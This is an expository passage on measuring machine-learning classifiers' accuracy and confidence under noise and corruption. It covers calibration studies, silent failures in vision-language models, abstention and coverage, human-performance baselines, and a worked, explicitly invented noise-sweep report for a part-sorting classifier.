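Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence under corruption. They tested image networks on 16 corruptions at five severities, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. (If a network is right on 60% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, the gap for those answers is 20 points.) These are the gaps over the 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10:

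| Method | Median gap | Gap exceeded by a quarter of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidences to match its accuracy on clean data. It works well on such data and under mild corruption, but the gap between confidence and accuracy becomes large as the corruption gets stronger. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the confidences got worse as corruption increased, so checking the confidences on clean inputs doesn't show whether they will be reliable under noise.

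More recent models have the same problem. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on BENCH-C, a set of multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. Corruption made 23.2% of the originally correct answers wrong and 10.0% of the originally wrong answers correct, so the overall loss of accuracy understates how many answers changed.

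They measured how far each answer's confidence was from the ideal, which is 100% for a correct answer and 0% for a wrong one. In 22.6% of all comparisons between a clean image and a corrupted one, this distance grew while the model became more certain, which is the pattern of a silent failure. In another 28.4%, it grew while the model became less certain. Many of the cases in this second group are harmless, because the group includes correct answers whose confidence fell only slightly.

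For answers that changed from right to wrong, the distance grew by 0.679 on average. If p is the clean confidence and q is the confidence in the new, wrong answer, the distance grows from 1 − p to q, so p + q averages 1.679. Since p can't exceed 1, the models gave these wrong answers with an average confidence of at least 68%. They were somewhat less certain than before, but a system that accepted any answer above 60% would have accepted many of these errors. BENCH-C contains only the 849 of 4,000 initial questions whose answers are sensitive to corruption, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use.

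A confidence signal can work well at moderate levels and stop working at severe ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify food in photographs, with four options per question. For Qwen2-VL-2B, darkening the photographs and adding noise had these effects:

| Low-light severity | Accuracy | Right answer has the higher confidence |
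|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 92% |
| 1 | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 22% | 62% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where confidence is the average probability of the words in the model's answer. At 50%, confidence is useless for finding errors. At severity 3, accuracy was 77 points lower than on clean images, but average confidence was only 6 points lower, and the confidence that the model stated in words was 3 points lower. With about 100 photographs per condition, the 62% could be chance, because its interval runs from 48% to 75% and includes 50%.

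This also happens with large models. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts up to three kinds of input to the same question. It reports that when two were corrupted, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measures silent failure by the share of wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. An evaluator who sets the threshold for high confidence in advance can calculate this share at each noise level from stored predictions and confidences. If the share stays large at the levels where accuracy collapses, the system needs a warning that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model.

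A separate warning that a channel has failed can be very effective if the system can use it. In MuViS-C, TST-ISensD's error was 48% above its clean error over the whole benchmark. When the system was told which channel had failed and replaced that channel's readings with their training average, the error was only 3.4% above clean. TST-ISensD had learned to work without any one channel, but it needed the average in place of a plausible wrong reading.

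### Abstention and coverage

A classifier that can abstain has two curves instead of one: coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those inputs. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives an example without noise. A network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 abstained whenever its output was too uncertain. It answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Abstaining removed about three quarters of the errors, but the network had classified about 65% of the rejected images correctly.

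Under noise, selective accuracy can stay high just because the classifier answers very few inputs. This table shows two invented versions of A that abstain when confidence is low. They have the same accuracy when forced to answer every input, but only the first version's confidence predicts its errors well.

| Level | Good guide: answered | Right, if answered | Wrong per 100 inputs | Poor guide: answered | Right, if answered | Wrong per 100 inputs |
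|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 98% | 2 | 98% | 93.5% | 6 |
| 8 | 35% | 94% | 2 | 90% | 41% | 53 |
| 9 | 5% | 90% | 1 | 88% | 14% | 76 |
| 10 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 85% | 10% | 77 |

The first version's selective accuracy is at least 90% at every noise level where it answers any inputs. But it answers only one input in 20 at level 9 and none at level 10, so a reader who saw its selective accuracy without its coverage would wrongly think that it tolerates strong noise. It is still far safer than the second version, which gives mostly wrong answers from level 8 on. Whether the first version is acceptable depends on what happens to the inputs it doesn't answer, since a clinic can repeat a recording but a moving car can't wait for a better input.

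Selective accuracy is undefined at a noise level where the classifier answers nothing. Gogulapati never replaces an undefined error rate with zero, and the same rule should apply to a noise sweep. Counting level 10 as 100% accurate, or leaving it out of the average, would reward the classifier for not answering.

An abstention rule set on clean inputs may fail under noise. Gogulapati's method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the long-run error rate among answered images is below a chosen limit, but only if future images come from the same source as those used to set the rule. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows what can happen when they don't. Its classifiers return every label whose score passes a threshold, so an answer can contain several labels or none. With thresholds set on clean ImageNet photographs, 6.3% of images received no label under a moderate change in brightness,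 and 75.7% received none under the strongest loss of contrast. Under that loss of contrast, only 5.3% of all images, or about 22% of those that received any label, got a set that included the right one. Rejecting three quarters of the images therefore did not make the remaining answers reliable.

In papers on such label sets, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right label, rather than the share of images the model answers. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) reports a coverage of 0.53 for the SigLIP model under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, against a target of 0.90, so 47% of the sets missed the right label. The sets were also very large at that severity, averaging 146 to 271 labels per image across the three model families tested.

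### People as a reference

Human performance can help set the threshold if the classifier will do a job that people do now. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image should not affect a classifier if it doesn't affect people. About 2,000 people saw ordinary and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. Hu and colleagues grouped the images by the amount of visible change, measured from 0 to 1, and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy fell below its level on the original images. For Gaussian noise, this limit was 0.91. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C stays below this limit, so that benchmark doesn't test the full range that people can handle.

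They then required a classifier to be at least as accurate within the human range as on the original images. None of 13 classifiers met this requirement with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls were often tiny. ResNet-50's accuracy was 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% with Gaussian noise, a loss of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61. With that standard error, it could pass only by scoring about one point higher with noise than without, which was impossible because it was already within half a point of 100%. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 is less robust than people. A fairer test would allow a small loss, such as one point, and require the upper end of the loss's confidence interval to be below that limit.

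The test also averages accuracy over the whole human range, so a classifier could fail near the limit of that range and still score well overall. In a noise sweep, the evaluator can avoid this by showing people the same noisy inputs and comparing their accuracy with the classifier's at each level. If people have no trouble at level 8, A's 40% accuracy at that level is a serious defect. If they are guessing, the application probably needs a better sensor rather than a better classifier.

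Human limits depend on the task and the conditions. Deciding whether an image contains a car is easier than naming its model, and people can often make out more when they have longer than a fifth of a second. For some inputs, such as raw radio signals, there is no useful human reference. Matching people isn't always enough either, because a use may require more accuracy than they can provide. Hu and colleagues also gave all strengths of each change equal weight, but noted that the right weights depend on the use. Heavy snow, for example, matters less for cars in the tropics.

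One of the two requirements can be checked without correct labels, by comparing the classifier's answers on altered images with its answers on the originals. This makes it useful for images collected in the field. However, a classifier can pass by being consistently wrong, so this check can't replace measuring accuracy.

The choice of severities can also hide differences in robustness between classifiers. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) samples the whole range of visible change instead of the five fixed severities used in ImageNet-C. Two versions of an image network called NoisyMix had almost the same average accuracy on ImageNet-C, but one was more robust over the continuous range.

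### A model report

A complete report of a sweep fits on one page. This example describes classifier A, with invented details for a machine that uses photographs to sort parts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Sorting parts; a wrong answer costs four times what a right one saves |
| Failure threshold | 80%, set before the test |
| Test set | 1,000 photographs, ten equally frequent classes |
| Noise | Independent Gaussian noise in each colour channel, pixel values from 0 to 1, added before normalisation, then clipped; one draw per photograph and level |
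| Noise levels | Ten values of σ from 0.02 to 0.64, in equal steps of 3.3 dB |
| Clean accuracy | 98.5% (95% interval 97.5–99.1%) |
| Chance level | 10% |
| Crossing level | Level 8 (σ = 0.30); passes at level 7 (σ = 0.20) |
| Source of the weights | 20,000 photographs from the factory over one year |
| Expected accuracy in use | 96.0%, with a sampling error of at most ±1.0 point |
| Sweep average | 73.8% |
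| Abstention | None; coverage is 100% at every level |

| Level | σ | Accuracy | Joint 95% interval | Weight | Meets 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 98% | 96.3–98.9% | 0.400 | yes |
| 2 | 0.029 | 98% | 96.3–98.9% | 0.250 | yes |
| 3 | 0.043 | 97% | 95.1–98.2% | 0.150 | yes |
| 4 | 0.063 | 97% | 95.1–98.2% | 0.080 | yes |
| 5 | 0.093 | 96% | 93.9–97.4% | 0.050 | yes |
| 6 | 0.137 | 95% | 92.7–96.6% | 0.030 | yes |
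| 7 | 0.202 | 93% | 90.4–94.9% | 0.020 | yes |
| 8 | 0.296 | 40% | 35.7–44.4% | 0.010 | no |
| 9 | 0.435 | 14% | 11.2–17.4% | 0.005 | no |
| 10 | 0.640 | 10% | 7.6–13.0% | 0.005 | no |

The ±1.0 point uncertainty accounts for the choice of photographs but not for errors in the weights. The crossing could be anywhere between σ = 0.20 and 0.30, and testing a few more noise levels in that range would locate it more precisely.

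With this report, the factory can accept the classifier if it also measures the noise in each photograph and sends those above σ = 0.20 to a person. People will then handle about 2% of the parts, and the classifier's expected accuracy on the rest will be 97.5%. The factory could not have found this rule from either average.

### When only the average is available

Suppose a paper had published only the 73.8%, which is the expected accuracy for an equal mix of the ten levels. Anywhere from zero to five levels could fail a threshold of 50%. At least one level must fail a threshold of 80%, and all ten might, since a classifier with 73.8% accuracy at every level has the same average.

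The reader could not tell at what noise level the failures begin or whether low confidence would reveal the errors, and could not calculate the expected accuracy for any other mix of noise levels. The reader can ask the researchers for the ten accuracies, which they must have had to calculate the average. If the researchers can't supply them, a reader with access to the classifier can repeat the sweep. Otherwise, the reader should treat the classifier as untested at the noise levels their use requires.
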